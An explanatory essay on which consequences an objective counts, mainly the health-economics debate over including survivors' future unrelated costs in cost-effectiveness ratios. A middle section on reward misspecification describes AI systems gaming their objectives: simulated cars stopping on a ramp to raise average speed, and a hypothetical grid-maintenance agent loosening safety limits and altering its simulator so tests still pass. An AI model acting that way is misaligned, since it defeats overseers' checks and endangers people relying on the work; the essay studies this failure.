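# Choosing which downstream consequences an AI objective is allowed to count

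## Objectives, consequences and the cost of extra years of life

A medical treatment that saves a life leads to later spending. Someone who survives a heart attack at 60 will probably need care for other illnesses over the following decades, and will draw a pension for as long as they live. An accountant who adds up that spending but assigns no value to the extra years of life can record the treatment as a loss. Every figure may be right, and the loss may still appear because of an earlier decision about which consequences to count.

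Health economists have argued over that decision for decades, and people who build AI systems make the same kind of decision whenever they give a system a goal. A few terms apply to both fields. An objective is the quantity that a person, institution or AI system tries to maximize or minimize. An optimizer is the person, institution or system that does this, such as a hospital board that wants the shortest waiting list or a program that adjusts its own behaviour to raise a score. The boundary is the rule that determines which consequences of an action count toward the objective. Every objective has a boundary, because none can include everything that follows from an action, but often nobody has written it down.

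### Four choices in every boundary

A boundary determines whose consequences count, over what period, through which causal routes, and whether both the costs and the benefits of each consequence are included. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that England's National Health Service (NHS) should fund, sets out its answers to these questions in a manual for people who assess new medicines.

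Economists use the term "perspective" for the choice of whose costs and benefits to count. NICE counts all health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers, but only costs to the NHS and public social services. It excludes the wages a patient can earn again after recovering. A treatment for drug misuse may also save money by reducing crime. A police force would count those savings, but NICE considers them only by agreement with the health department and reports them separately.

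Under the manual, the analysis should cover a period long enough to show every important difference between the treatments, which means the patient's whole lifetime if one treatment keeps people alive longer than another. NICE also discounts both costs and health effects at 3.5% a year, so a cost incurred in twenty years is counted at about half its value.

Whether a consequence counts can depend on how it was caused, which is easy to overlook. If a heart drug adds five years to a life, NICE includes the cost of heart care in those years but excludes the cost of unrelated care. It may therefore count one hospital bill and exclude another for the same patient in the same month. The designer of a video recommender faces a similar choice about which viewing time to count if the system can raise it either by finding better videos or by making users more compulsive.

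The accountant in the opening example got the remaining choice wrong by counting the costs of the patient's later years against the cure but not counting their benefits. This is a one-sided count, which includes the costs of a consequence but not its benefits, or the reverse. *Future Costs in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (de Vries, van Baal and Brouwer, 2018), a review of the economic debate, describes the reverse case. Estimates of how long and how well survivors live usually come from people who also receive ordinary care for other illnesses, so an analysis that leaves out the cost of that care still counts the health it produces.

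### QALYs, ICERs and thresholds

To compare a cancer drug with a hip operation, analysts need a common unit of health. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by a quality weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. In England the weights come from a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, combined with surveys of how the public values the states that patients report. A state that people judge worse than death gets a negative weight. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, illustrates the arithmetic with an invented patient, Helen, who would live three years at a weight of 0.61 without treatment and five years at 0.97 with it:

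QALYs gained = (0.97 × 5) − (0.61 × 3) = 4.85 − 1.83 = 3.02

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, or ICER, is the extra cost of an option divided by the extra QALYs it brings. Suppose that Helen's treatment costs the NHS £60,400 more than leaving her untreated, and ignore discounting:

ICER = £60,400 ÷ 3.02 = £20,000 per QALY

The threshold is the highest ICER at which a health system will normally pay. NICE has used a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY since April 2026. The earlier range was £20,000 to £30,000, and NICE keeps a much higher one, £100,000 to £300,000, for ultra-rare diseases. A threshold is needed at all because the budget is fixed, and money spent on one patient is not there for another. If the NHS can buy a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, then treating Helen uses up

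£60,400 ÷ £25,000 = 2.42 QALYs

of other people's health and yields 3.02 of hers, a net gain of 0.6. The reasoning depends on the threshold being close to what the NHS really gives up, and POST reports that some researchers think NICE's figure lacks a strong empirical basis. Perspective matters here as well. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in its own appraisals, because it is estimating what health is worth to society and not what a limited health budget can buy.

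### Costs that arise because the patient is alive

The £60,400 also includes only some of the consequences of Helen's treatment. The treatment gives her two more years of life, and in those years she will see doctors, eat and pay rent.

De Vries and colleagues classify such spending by its connection to the original illness. After a heart attack, routine visits to a cardiologist are a future related medical cost, because they treat the same disease. If the patient later breaks a leg, treating it is a future unrelated medical cost. The heart treatment did not cause the fracture, but without it the patient would not have lived long enough to break the leg. Future non-medical costs are the food, housing and travel of the added years, minus whatever the person produces by working, so they depend heavily on age. One Danish study cited in the review found that people produce more than they consume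 only between the ages of 24 and 62. On this measure, saving a 40-year-old worker brings in money, while saving a 75-year-old pensioner costs money.

The pension itself is a transfer, which *An Introduction to Costing and the Types of Costs* (Turner, Rivillas-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines as a flow of money that uses up no resources and only moves the power to use them from one party to another. A longer life means more pension payments, which are a loss in the treasury's accounts. In society's accounts, the pensioner gains what the taxpayer pays, so the payments cancel out and only the food and heating that the pensioner consumes remain as a cost. Studies that found early deaths from smoking save the state money depend heavily on which of these accounts they used.

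Counting the medical costs of extra years of life can change an ICER substantially. A Dutch assessment of a heart failure drug, for patients with an average age of 75, estimated a gain of 0.33 QALYs and an ICER of €17,600 per QALY. The drug also lengthened life by 0.39 years, during which patients would incur about €2,950 in medical costs unrelated to their hearts. Including those costs raised the ICER by half, to €26,491, although the drug, its price and its health effects were the same. The ICER remained below the applicable threshold of €50,000.

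The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) changed more in a Swedish assessment of pomalidomide, a drug for late-stage bone marrow cancer. The patients were 64 on average and most of their added life fell in retirement, so including the work they might still do lowered the ICER by only €457, to €56,225. Including what they would consume, nearly all of it non-medical, raised it to €84,867. Swedish authorities agreed to pay for the drug anyway. Economists have long disputed whether such costs, which are not negligible, belong in the ratio.

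### Reward, episode and horizon

AI developers draw boundaries through the numbers they use in training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts itself so that it collects larger numbers in future. The number is the reward. An episode is one run of the task from start to end, and the horizon is how far ahead the rewards count. With a horizon of *H* steps, the simplest version of the objective is a plain sum:

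total = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained programs to give insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the program reads the patient's blood glucose and chooses a dose. One run of the simulation is an episode. The reward might be high when glucose is in a healthy range and low when it is dangerous. If the objective counted only the next hour (a one-hour horizon), a dose that caused dangerously low glucose three hours later would look harmless, much as an assessment that stopped at the end of a clinical trial would miss a drug's late side effects.

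Chatbots and coding assistants learn from rewards too, though often the system gets a single number for a whole answer or task. That number may be the count of software tests the code passes, or the output of a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In either case, a consequence that never changes the reward falls outside the objective's boundary and has no effect on training.

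### Why a search makes boundary errors worse

NICE's committees recommend about 70 medicines a year, roughly nine in ten of those they evaluate. Companies developed each medicine to treat a disease. If the manual's boundary is slightly wrong, the committees will rank some medicines in the wrong order, but nobody designed the medicines to benefit from the mistake. Companies may, however, set prices to benefit from it. A human analyst who finds a result absurd can also recheck the assumptions.

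An optimizer with many possible actions searches for whichever scores best, rather than choosing from a list it is given. An action that causes harm that the objective doesn't count often scores better than one that avoids such harm, because the harm makes gains possible without lowering the score.

Pan and colleagues observed this in a traffic simulator, where a learning program controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The real goal was short journeys, but the reward was average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp and never merge, so that the more numerous cars on the highway could keep moving. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. When the researchers measured speed only near the merge, which is a boundary error in the strictest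 sense, performance on the real goal again dropped suddenly as the networks grew. In both cases the reward was the same for networks of every size, but the smaller ones had not found the bad solution.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect an optimizer to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. Suppose a person values several things, resources are limited, and the optimizer's objective mentions only some of those things. As long as an unmentioned thing is above its lowest possible level, the optimizer can reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for something the objective counts. It can stop only when every unmentioned thing has reached its minimum.

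Their example is a content recommender whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Users' attention and screen space are finite, which the model expresses as a limit on the sum of squares:

U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

No item can fall below zero. The best arrangement gives every item 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the designer rewards only A and B because they are easier to measure. The optimizer will raise both to about 7.07 and let C and D fall to zero. The optimizer's score rises from 10 to 14.1, while the designer's total falls from 20 to 14.1.

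How much harm follows depends on how far the items left out of the objective can fall. Leaving out a consequence that cannot get much worse does little harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the unmentioned items to their minimum need not be a bad outcome. Losses become unlimited only if those items can fall far enough and no item can increase without limit while overall welfare holds up.

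The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that employees shift their effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) extends this result to AI systems. In its model, an agent gives an unmeasured quality the weight (1 − λ)w, where w is the quality's true importance and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the agent follows its evaluation rather than the goal behind it. A nurse who cares about patients has a low λ and does much that no target rewards. For a system whose behaviour comes mostly from training on the score, λ may be close to 1, in which case the system gives almost no weight to anything unmeasured.

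Competence is therefore part of the danger. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing periodic safety simulations. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A very capable one could notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the limits that trigger them, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Its reward would rise, and so would the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The grid is a thought experiment. The main theorem behind it assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, though a second version allows for groups of similar outcomes. The paper also proves that a sufficiently restrained optimizer can do some good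 even with a poor objective.

Not every flawed reward leads to harm. Pan and colleagues tested nine, and five led to worse results on the true goal. In one of the other four, they rewarded a program for keeping a plane alive in the video game *Riverraid* while shooting as little as possible, but the true goal was a high game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints.

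## Should the later costs of people who survive be counted?

Take two invented drugs, A and B, which each cost £30,000 per patient. Drug A adds two years of life at a quality weight of 0.75, a gain of 1.5 QALYs. Drug B adds no time, but it improves the years that patients already have by 1.2 QALYs in total. During the two years that drug A adds, each patient needs £8,000 a year of care for illnesses that have nothing to do with the drug. If the analyst leaves that care out and ignores discounting, drug A is the better buy:

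A: £30,000 ÷ 1.5 = £20,000 per QALY

B: £30,000 ÷ 1.2 = £25,000 per QALY

If the analyst includes the care, the ratio for drug A rises by half:

A: (£30,000 + 2 × £8,000) ÷ 1.5 = £30,667 per QALY

The ratio for drug B stays at £25,000, because nobody who takes it lives any longer, and B becomes the better buy.

Economists have tried to work out which ranking is right by modeling what a decision maker wants and what money is available, then deriving the ratio that leads to the best use of that money. Their models have given conflicting answers since 1997, mostly because some include the chance of surviving in the budget and others don't.

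### The two models of 1997

In *Future costs and the future of cost-effectiveness analysis*, Garber and Phelps (2008) look back on a model they published in 1997. They had wanted to know when a health system that accepts every treatment below a fixed ICER threshold would choose the same treatments as one that puts a money value on health and weighs it directly against cost.

In the model, a person has a fixed income in each period of life and divides the first period's income between ordinary consumption and medical treatment. Treatment raises the chance of being alive in later periods, or the quality of life in them. The person maximizes

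U₀(Y₀ − treatment) + F₁ × U₁(Y₁) + F₂ × U₂(Y₂) + …

where U is well-being in a period, Y is income and F is the chance of still being alive. At the best level of spending, the last pound spent on each treatment buys the same amount of health, so one threshold works for all of them. It equals the well-being of the first period divided by the well-being that one more pound would add in that period.

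Garber and Phelps then added later unrelated medical costs to the cost-effectiveness ratio and found that the right threshold rose by a constant. Suppose each QALY gained adds £6,000 of later costs. Treatments that cost £10,000 and £30,000 per QALY now cost £16,000 and £36,000, and a threshold of £25,000 becomes £31,000. The health system still accepts the cheaper treatment and rejects the more expensive one. An analyst could therefore include unrelated costs or leave them out, as long as the threshold did the same.

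They called later spending "unrelated" to a treatment only if, given that the person is alive, the best amount to spend does not depend on whether the person had the treatment. Successful surgery after an accident roughly fits this definition. Preventive care does not, since its purpose is to change what later care a person needs. Cancer treatment in early adulthood seemed a plausible example until doctors learned that survivors have a higher risk of second cancers.

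The constant also assumes that earnings and consumption do not vary with age, and that people at every age consume exactly what they produce. De Vries and colleagues consider these assumptions hard to justify, and add that the model did not properly handle the choice between longer life and better life. This matters because a QALY from drug A brings £10,667 of later costs and a QALY from drug B brings none, so no single adjustment to the threshold can make up for leaving those costs out.

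Meltzer (1997) came to the opposite conclusion in *Accounting for future costs in medical cost-effectiveness analysis*, published in the same issue. In his model, people could borrow and save, and so consume more than they earned at some ages and less at others. Under that assumption, an analysis agrees with what is best over a whole lifetime only if it includes all future spending, medical and non-medical. The cost-effectiveness ratio then has two parts, the current cost of the treatment and the net cost of the life that follows. Meltzer concluded that the usual methods, which counted only the costs of related illnesses, overstated the value for money of extending older people's lives relative to improving those lives.

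### Where survival enters the budget

A version with two periods is enough to show the difference. A person is certainly alive in the first period and is alive in the second with probability p, which treatment can raise. In the first period the person earns y₁, consumes c₁ and spends a on treatment. In the second, if alive, the person earns y₂, consumes c₂ and needs unrelated medical care costing m. The aim is the same in both models:

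maximize U(c₁) + p × U(c₂)

In the spirit of Garber and Phelps, each period has its own budget:

c₁ + a = y₁ and c₂ + m = y₂

Here p multiplies well-being but no sum of money. A treatment that raises p makes the second period more likely, and the second period pays for itself by assumption. Meltzer's approach has one budget for the whole of life:

c₁ + a + p × (c₂ + m) = y₁ + p × y₂

Now p also multiplies an amount of money. Each extra survivor adds c₂ + m − y₂, their total consumption minus their earnings, to what the budget must cover.

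Suppose a treatment costs £2,000 and raises the chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6, so it costs £20,000 per extra survivor. If a survivor consumes £14,000 of ordinary goods and £8,000 of medical care and earns £4,000, the net later cost is £18,000, and the full cost per extra survivor is £38,000. For a younger patient who consumes the same but earns £30,000, the net later cost is −£8,000 and the full cost falls to £12,000. The full cost stays at £20,000 only if the patient earns exactly the £22,000 they consume, and Garber and Phelps in effect assumed that every patient's earnings and consumption match in this way.

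A budget that contains a probability makes sense for a large group that shares its money, though it can look odd for a single person, who is either alive or dead. Suppose 1,000 people have set aside £9 million to cover what survivors will consume beyond their earnings. If 500 survive, the fund pays each of them £18,000. If treatment raises the number to 600, the fund needs another £1.8 million to keep paying that amount, or it must reduce each payment to £15,000. Economists call this an annuity, an arrangement that pays people an income for as long as they live.

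Lee (2008), in *Future costs in cost effectiveness analysis*, generalized the model of Garber and Phelps and reproduced Meltzer's result, but traced it to treating the budget as an annuity, which he considered problematic. With a different budget, counting unrelated costs distorted decisions. He still wanted related costs included in the cost-effectiveness ratio.

Garber and Phelps called this good news for analysts, partly because it spared them a difficult estimate. They pointed out that earnings are a poor measure of the income of old people, who live largely on money from other sources. Lee would have counted pensions and income from assets too, but Meltzer (2008), in *Response to "Future costs and the future of cost-effectiveness analysis"*, rejected this because a pension is only a transfer.

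A few months later, Feenstra, van Baal and colleagues (2008) called Lee's budget "unrealistic and uncommon" in *Future costs in economic evaluation*. They argued that his model, applied to the way analysts actually evaluate treatments, implied that unrelated medical costs belong in the ratio. If the budget includes the probability of survival, longer life expectancy necessarily increases later spending. Without that probability, as de Vries and colleagues put the criticism, the model never meaningfully contained those costs, so it could not show that leaving them out was harmless.

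The right budget depends on who pays, so the algebra alone cannot determine it. Separate budgets describe a person who lives on each year's income, with no savings, loans or insurance. They poorly describe a tax-funded health service, which pays for a survivor's broken leg with money that could have treated somebody else.

### A fixed health budget

*Future Costs, Fixed Healthcare Budgets, and the Decision Rules of Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (van Baal, Meltzer and Brouwer, 2016) models a payer that wants as many QALYs as possible from a fixed healthcare budget. The model excludes wages, savings and rent because they don't flow into or out of that budget. It includes both related and unrelated medical costs, because caring for each survivor leaves less money for everyone else.

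Counting more costs can lead to more health. Suppose a health service gives drug A to 100 patients. It spends £3 million on the drug and then £1.6 million on the patients' unrelated care, a total of £4.6 million for 150 QALYs. The same money would have treated 153 patients with drug B and produced 184 QALYs. By leaving out the cost of later care, the service would have chosen drug A and lost 34 QALYs. The people who lose them are patients the service can no longer afford to treat, and nobody can name them.

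*Future unrelated medical costs need to be considered in cost effectiveness analysis* (2018) makes the same point with the example of a family in a poor country. A 62-year-old member needs dialysis, a regular treatment that does the work of failed kidneys, and the family can just afford it. She then develops an unrelated cancer. Without the dialysis bills, the family could borrow money for chemotherapy and manage the repayments. Paying for both would ruin them, and the children would have to leave school to work. An adviser who left out the dialysis because it is unrelated to the cancer would give the family bad advice.

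If later costs are counted for a new drug, they must also be counted in the threshold. When the existing care that the drug displaces kept people alive, giving it up also removes some later costs. Suppose that the existing care costs £25,000 per QALY and brings the same later costs per QALY as drug A. Its full cost is £35,667 per QALY, so drug A, at £30,667, is worth adopting. If the existing care only improved quality of life, as drug B does, the threshold stays at £25,000 and drug A fails. Morton, Adler and colleagues (2016), in *Unrelated Future Costs and Unrelated Future Benefits*, make adjusting the threshold in this way a condition of counting survivors' costs at all. An analyst who adds later costs to a new drug but not to the care it replaces introduces a new error, so Garber and Phelps were right that the ratio and the threshold have to be calculated consistently.

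The economists who favour inclusion are a small group. Pieter van Baal and Werner Brouwer worked on both the reply to Lee and the fixed-budget model. They also wrote a review with de Vries, in which they conclude that the assumptions behind the opposing models are too restrictive to be relevant in practice. In *The relevance of future, unrelated health costs in economic evaluation*, a report for NICE, Kearns (2020) accepts that the theory favours inclusion but is wary of relying on it, because the models usually assume that unrelated costs depend only on age, while real costs rise steeply as death approaches.

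That objection can change the size of the effect considerably. Suppose the £8,000 a year for drug A's patients is an average: one in ten dies each year and needs £35,000 of care in that last year, while the others need £5,000. Drug A postpones a patient's last year of life but doesn't add another. It therefore adds two ordinary years, which cost £10,000 rather than £16,000, and its ratio is £26,667. Drug B is still better value, but by a much smaller margin.

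### Does paying for a treatment commit anyone to later care?

Some health economists give a different reason for leaving out unrelated care. A health service that pays for a patient's heart drug today has not committed to treating that patient's broken leg in ten years. If the leg breaks, the service can decide then whether treating it is worth the money. On this view, an analyst should judge the heart drug without counting either the costs or the benefits of unrelated care.

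But the commitment argument applies equally to related care. The service has not promised to pay for visits to the cardiologist either, and could decide about those when they fall due. Yet analysts count them, and defenders of the argument do not propose to stop. De Vries and colleagues observe that the argument gives no reason to treat the cardiologist and the broken leg differently. Anyone who applied it consistently would have to leave out nearly all future care, including the check-ups that make the heart drug work.

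Morton and colleagues take the idea of commitment more seriously but still reject the conclusion. They start from the British Treasury's guidance, under which a cost is relevant if the decision at hand can affect it. A new technology can create needs that a health service could not refuse to meet, for political or ethical reasons. If doctors save the life of a 30-year-old in 2015, nobody knows what it will cost to treat her dementia in 2065, or whether anyone will still get dementia. An analyst could count nothing, because no decision has yet been made about 2065, or could assume that she will receive roughly the care that an 80-year-old received in 2015. The second approach may be wrong, and the analyst can test other assumptions, but assuming a cost of zero is almost certainly worse.

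The commitment argument keeps some force where later care might really be refused. *Cost, context and decisions in Health Economics and cost-effectiveness analysis* treats every cost as belonging to a particular decision, so whether unrelated care counts depends on who is deciding and what they are committing themselves to. For most patients, however, refusal is hard to imagine. No health service would turn away a man with pneumonia just because a childhood vaccine had saved his life.

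Kearns reports a harder objection from the economist Anthony Culyer, that counting every cost that follows from survival leaves no obvious place to stop. A girl who survives a childhood illness may later give birth, and the birth, her child's medical care and the care of that child's children will all cost money. Culyer called this an "ad nauseam problem of infinite regress". Kearns concludes that somebody will have to draw a line for practical reasons. Because grandchildren also use the health service, the fixed-budget model doesn't help decide where to draw it.

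### Count the costs that produce the benefits you count

John Nyman, a health economist, proposed a way to decide which costs belong in the ratio by looking first at the benefits. Nyman (2004), in *Should the consumption of survivors be included as a cost in cost–utility analysis?*, sets out three rules:

- Include a cost if it pays for resources that directly produce the benefit in the bottom half of the ratio.
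- Exclude a cost if it pays for resources that produce some other benefit, which the ratio does not measure, even if the treatment caused the spending.
- Include a cost if the treatment causes it and it produces no benefit at all.

The rule about measured benefits covers unrelated medical care. This care helps keep survivors alive and well, and the ratio includes their QALYs, so it should include the cost of the care too. If a drug makes a driver drowsy and he hits a wall, the repair bill would count under the last rule. The rules also suggest an answer to Culyer. An analysis that does not count the health of a survivor's future children need not count the children's medical care, though it should count the mother's care when she gives birth.

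Morton and colleagues arrange the possibilities in a two-by-two table, according to whether an analysis includes the costs of unrelated care and whether it includes the benefits. To fill it in for drug A, suppose that without any unrelated care the drug would yield only 0.6 QALYs, because some patients would soon die of something else and others would live in worse health. The results, per QALY, are:

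| | With the benefits of unrelated care (1.5 QALYs) | Without those benefits (0.6 QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| **With the costs of unrelated care (£46,000)** | £30,667 | £76,667 |
| **Without those costs (£30,000)** | £20,000 | £50,000 |

The drug, the patients and the later care are the same in all four cells, but the highest figure is nearly four times the lowest. The figures of £30,667 and £50,000 come from consistent analyses, and the other two come from one-sided counts. Common practice gives £20,000, which must be the lowest of the four because it divides the smaller cost by the larger benefit. Morton and colleagues find it hard to see why this should be any more acceptable than the opposite error, which gives £76,667. Kearns found no evidence that anyone makes that error.

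Kearns has some doubts about whether analysts already count the benefits. One review of 71 submissions to NICE from 2005 to 2008 found that only six reduced patients' quality weights as they aged, and another of 214 British assessments found that only 24 used survival data from outside the clinical trial. This suggests that many analysts did not use data on the general population's health at all. But patients in clinical trials also receive ordinary care, such as treatment for pneumonia, so their survival already reflects it. And an analyst who ignores the illnesses of old age overestimates survivors' health, which makes the imbalance worse.

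An analyst could restore consistency by leaving out the benefits instead of adding the costs, but that would require knowing the 0.6, which can rarely be found. In rich countries, few people get treatment for one disease but go without it for all their others. In countries where many do go without, records are poor and people face other dangers, such as infections and bad sanitation. Dialysis is an exception, because doctors know that patients with failed kidneys soon die without it. The costs are much easier to estimate. Analysts can multiply average medical spending at each age by the number of extra people alive at that age. They also don't need to decide which illnesses are related, which can be very hard for a disease such as rheumatoid arthritis that may be connected to many others.

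### Cost-effective care cannot make a cost-effective drug fail

There is another reason to prefer £30,667 to £50,000. In the example, unrelated care costs £16,000 and produces the difference between 1.5 and 0.6 QALYs, which is 0.9. On its own it costs £17,778 per QALY. The combined ratio is an average of the drug's ratio and the care's ratio, weighted by how many QALYs each provides:

(0.6 ÷ 1.5) × £50,000 + (0.9 ÷ 1.5) × £17,778 = £20,000 + £10,667 = £30,667

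More generally, if a drug costs C₁ and yields Q₁ QALYs on its own, and later care costs C₂ and yields Q₂, then

(C₁ + C₂) ÷ (Q₁ + Q₂)

always lies between C₁ ÷ Q₁ and C₂ ÷ Q₂. If both of those are below the threshold, the combined ratio must be below it too. Cut the price of drug A to £12,000 and set the threshold at £25,000. The drug alone costs £20,000 per QALY and passes. With both sides of the later care included, it costs £28,000 ÷ 1.5 = £18,667, and it still passes.

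This does not protect a drug that looked cost-effective only because later benefits were counted and later costs were not. Counted that way, drug A at its original price costs £20,000 per QALY and passes a £25,000 threshold, but it fails once the later costs are included. It was never cost-effective on its own, at £50,000 per QALY. The one-sided count credited it with 0.9 QALYs that other treatments produced and the health service paid for separately.

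Judging drugs in isolation also has a drawback. At a threshold of £35,000 per QALY, drug A alone fails. Yet the drug and the later care together produce 1.5 QALYs for £46,000, which would produce only 1.31 if spent elsewhere. The drug keeps the patient alive to benefit from good-value care, but an isolated analysis doesn't count this in the drug's favour. Van Baal, Feenstra and colleagues (2007), in *Unrelated medical care in life years gained and the cost utility of primary prevention*, compared the four ways of counting for programmes that help people stop smoking. They found that only the ratio with both costs and effects was consistent and matched a decision somebody might really face.

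All of this depends on later care being good value. Garber and Phelps note that their own model, Meltzer's and Lee's all assume that people choose future medical spending optimally. Dialysis often violates this assumption. Suppose it costs £30,000 a year and patients live at a quality weight of 0.6, which comes to £50,000 per QALY. A drug that keeps these patients alive for another year then fails a £35,000 threshold even if the manufacturer gives it away. The calculation correctly measures what the health budget loses, but many people find it hard to accept that a free and effective drug could be too expensive.

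### Food, rent and wages

The case for counting unrelated medical care is harder to make for everything else that survivors consume. Meltzer wanted to include this other consumption in the cost-effectiveness ratio too, from society's perspective, and assumed that the measure of benefit captures all the well-being people get from it. But QALYs are supposed to measure health. If a survivor enjoys a holiday and the quality weight reflects only pain, mood and mobility, the ratio includes the price of the holiday but not the pleasure. Nyman would therefore leave survivors' consumption and earnings out of existing analyses.

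His rules do not fully settle the matter, because people also need food and shelter to stay alive. A survivor's groceries help produce the QALYs in the ratio just as antibiotics do, and by that reasoning the ratio should include at least a minimum of consumption. It is also unclear what people consider when they judge how bad an illness would be. In an experiment by Adarkwah and colleagues, described by de Vries and colleagues, telling people to consider how illness would affect their enjoyment of consumption and leisure made no difference to their answers. Among people not given this instruction, those who considered the effect anyway rated the illnesses as worse. Existing quality weights may therefore include some of the benefits of consumption, in amounts that nobody has measured.

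*Measurement of QALYS and the welfare implications of survivor consumption and leisure forgone* (Nyman, 2011) gives another reason to leave consumption out. People buy their own food and holidays only when they think them worth the price, so an analyst can assume that the benefits exceed the costs. Medical care is different, since patients often cannot judge what it will do and someone else usually pays. But even if consumption always leaves people better off, the gain may be larger after one treatment than after another, and an analysis that compares treatments needs to account for the difference. De Vries and colleagues advise analysts to report these costs separately from the ratio for now.

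## How official rules draw the line, and which patients lose by it

Most official guidelines that take a position on unrelated medical costs exclude them. For his 2020 report to NICE, Kearns compared 40 sets of guidelines. Fifteen exclude these costs, including those of England, Germany, Norway, Japan and New Zealand. Five include them: those of the Netherlands, Israel and Thailand, and two from the United States. Canada's agency and the World Health Organization ask only that analysts be consistent, and the other 18 make no recommendation.

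Few of the guidelines give a reason for leaving out later costs. New Zealand's medicines agency, Pharmac, argues that these costs are hard to estimate and that counting them would bias decisions against treatments that extend life. Supporters of counting them see the opposite bias, arguing that leaving them out favours longer life over better life. The French association of health economists assumes that people's lifetime insurance contributions match their lifetime health spending. That may be true of a child whose life a vaccine saves, but it is not true of an 80-year-old who gains two years from a drug, because she has already paid most of her contributions.

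Guidelines that include the costs of unrelated care do not always make the count consistent. Only two of the five call for adjusting patients' quality weights for age, and none covers how that care affects survival.

### Countries that changed their rules

In 2016, the Netherlands made it compulsory to count unrelated medical costs. To help analysts do so, researchers built a free online tool called PAID, short for Practical Application to Include future Disease costs. It divides Dutch health spending among 99 diseases. An analyst selects the diseases the study already covers, and the tool removes their costs so they aren't counted twice. It then gives the remaining cost per person by age and sex, with separate figures for the last year of life. The tool assumes that a 50-year-old patient will cost as much in thirty years as an 80-year-old costs today.

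Kearns describes three studies that used the tool. In one, vaccinating children against flu went from saving money to costing money. In another, the ICER of a heart failure drug rose by about half. In the third, the ICER of a multiple sclerosis drug hardly changed.

In the United States, the influential advice comes from the Panel on Cost-Effectiveness in Health and Medicine, whose recommendations are not binding. In 1996, the first panel could not agree on which future costs to count and left the decision to analysts. In 2016, the second panel recommended counting all future costs, including non-medical ones.

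Sweden's 2013 guidelines went further, requiring analysts to count everything that survivors would consume, medical or not, minus what they would produce. The public and patient groups objected, and de Vries and colleagues report that the 2015 and 2017 versions require only related medical costs and the value of survivors' extra work. These versions count what survivors produce but not the rest of what they consume, which makes treatments for people of working age look better value but gives no such advantage to treatments for pensioners.

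Experts also disagree about whether to count unrelated medical costs. In *Consensus-based cross-European recommendations for the identification, measurement and valuation of costs*, Van Lier, Bosmans and colleagues (2017) invited 110 European specialists to answer several rounds of questions, and 26 took part in at least one. The researchers counted 67% agreement as consensus. Everyone agreed that analysts should include related medical costs. In the first round, 53% of the 19 respondents favoured including unrelated costs, and in the second, 50% of the 16 respondents did. With so few people answering, the small drop means little. Opponents thought the calculations needed too many assumptions. A separate committee of four made the final decision, recommending inclusion whenever a treatment is expected to extend life, because the later care uses real resources.

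### When a drug fails even if it is free

NICE has kept its exclusion. Under paragraph 4.4.11 of its manual, as updated in March 2026, analysts must include the cost of related care in the added years but "exclude costs that are unrelated to the condition or technology of interest". Paragraph 4.4.16 makes an exception that lets a committee look at results with even some related costs taken out, whereas most economists in this debate want an exception in the opposite direction.

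The reason for the exception is easiest to see with drug A, the invented drug that adds two years of life at a quality weight of 0.75. Suppose its patients need other care costing £30,000 a year. That care alone costs

(2 × £30,000) ÷ 1.5 QALYs = £40,000 per QALY

NICE's normal range ends at £35,000, so drug A fails even if the manufacturer gives it away. The manufacturer would have to pay the NHS £7,500 per patient to bring the ratio down to £35,000. If it improved the drug so that patients gained four years, the drug would be harder to approve, because the payment would double to £15,000.

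All of this depends on whether the analyst calls the other care related. At drug A's original price of £30,000, the results are:

Related: (£30,000 + £60,000) ÷ 1.5 = £60,000 per QALY

Unrelated: £30,000 ÷ 1.5 = £20,000 per QALY

A patient on dialysis might take one drug for a complication of kidney failure and another for cancer. The cost of dialysis would count against the first drug, because dialysis treats the same condition, but it would not count against the cancer drug, even though the NHS would spend the same money in either case.

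Even for a kidney drug, economists can disagree about whether dialysis is a related cost. Phosphate binders control a mineral that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. They do not change how much dialysis a patient needs each year, so they raise its total cost only if they keep the patient alive for longer. Some economists therefore classify the dialysis as unrelated. An analyst using that test would leave it out, while one who classifies costs by disease would include it because it treats the same failed kidneys.

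Under paragraph 4.4.16, if a treatment extends the lives of people whose existing care is expensive or poor value, a committee may see a second analysis "with the background care costs removed", which it must consider alongside the standard result. NICE asks the committee to consider how much costs outside the treatment itself affect the result, and whether the NHS already provides care that would fail the usual test. The committee also considers whether the expensive care is separate from the treatment's direct consequences, such as side effects, and whether a commercial deal could solve the problem, which no price cut could do for drug A.

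The second analysis leaves out the cost of dialysis but still counts the years of life that dialysis makes possible. Kearns points out that a consistent analysis would also leave out the health effects of dialysis, though these may be difficult to identify. Since patients with failed kidneys soon die without dialysis, leaving out those effects would remove most of the drug's benefit.

Removing only the costs also greatly raises the price a manufacturer could charge. With the £30,000 a year left out, drug A would meet a threshold of £35,000 per QALY at any price up to £52,500. At that price the NHS would spend £112,500 on the drug and the other care together, or £75,000 per QALY, but a committee that saw only the second analysis would not know this.

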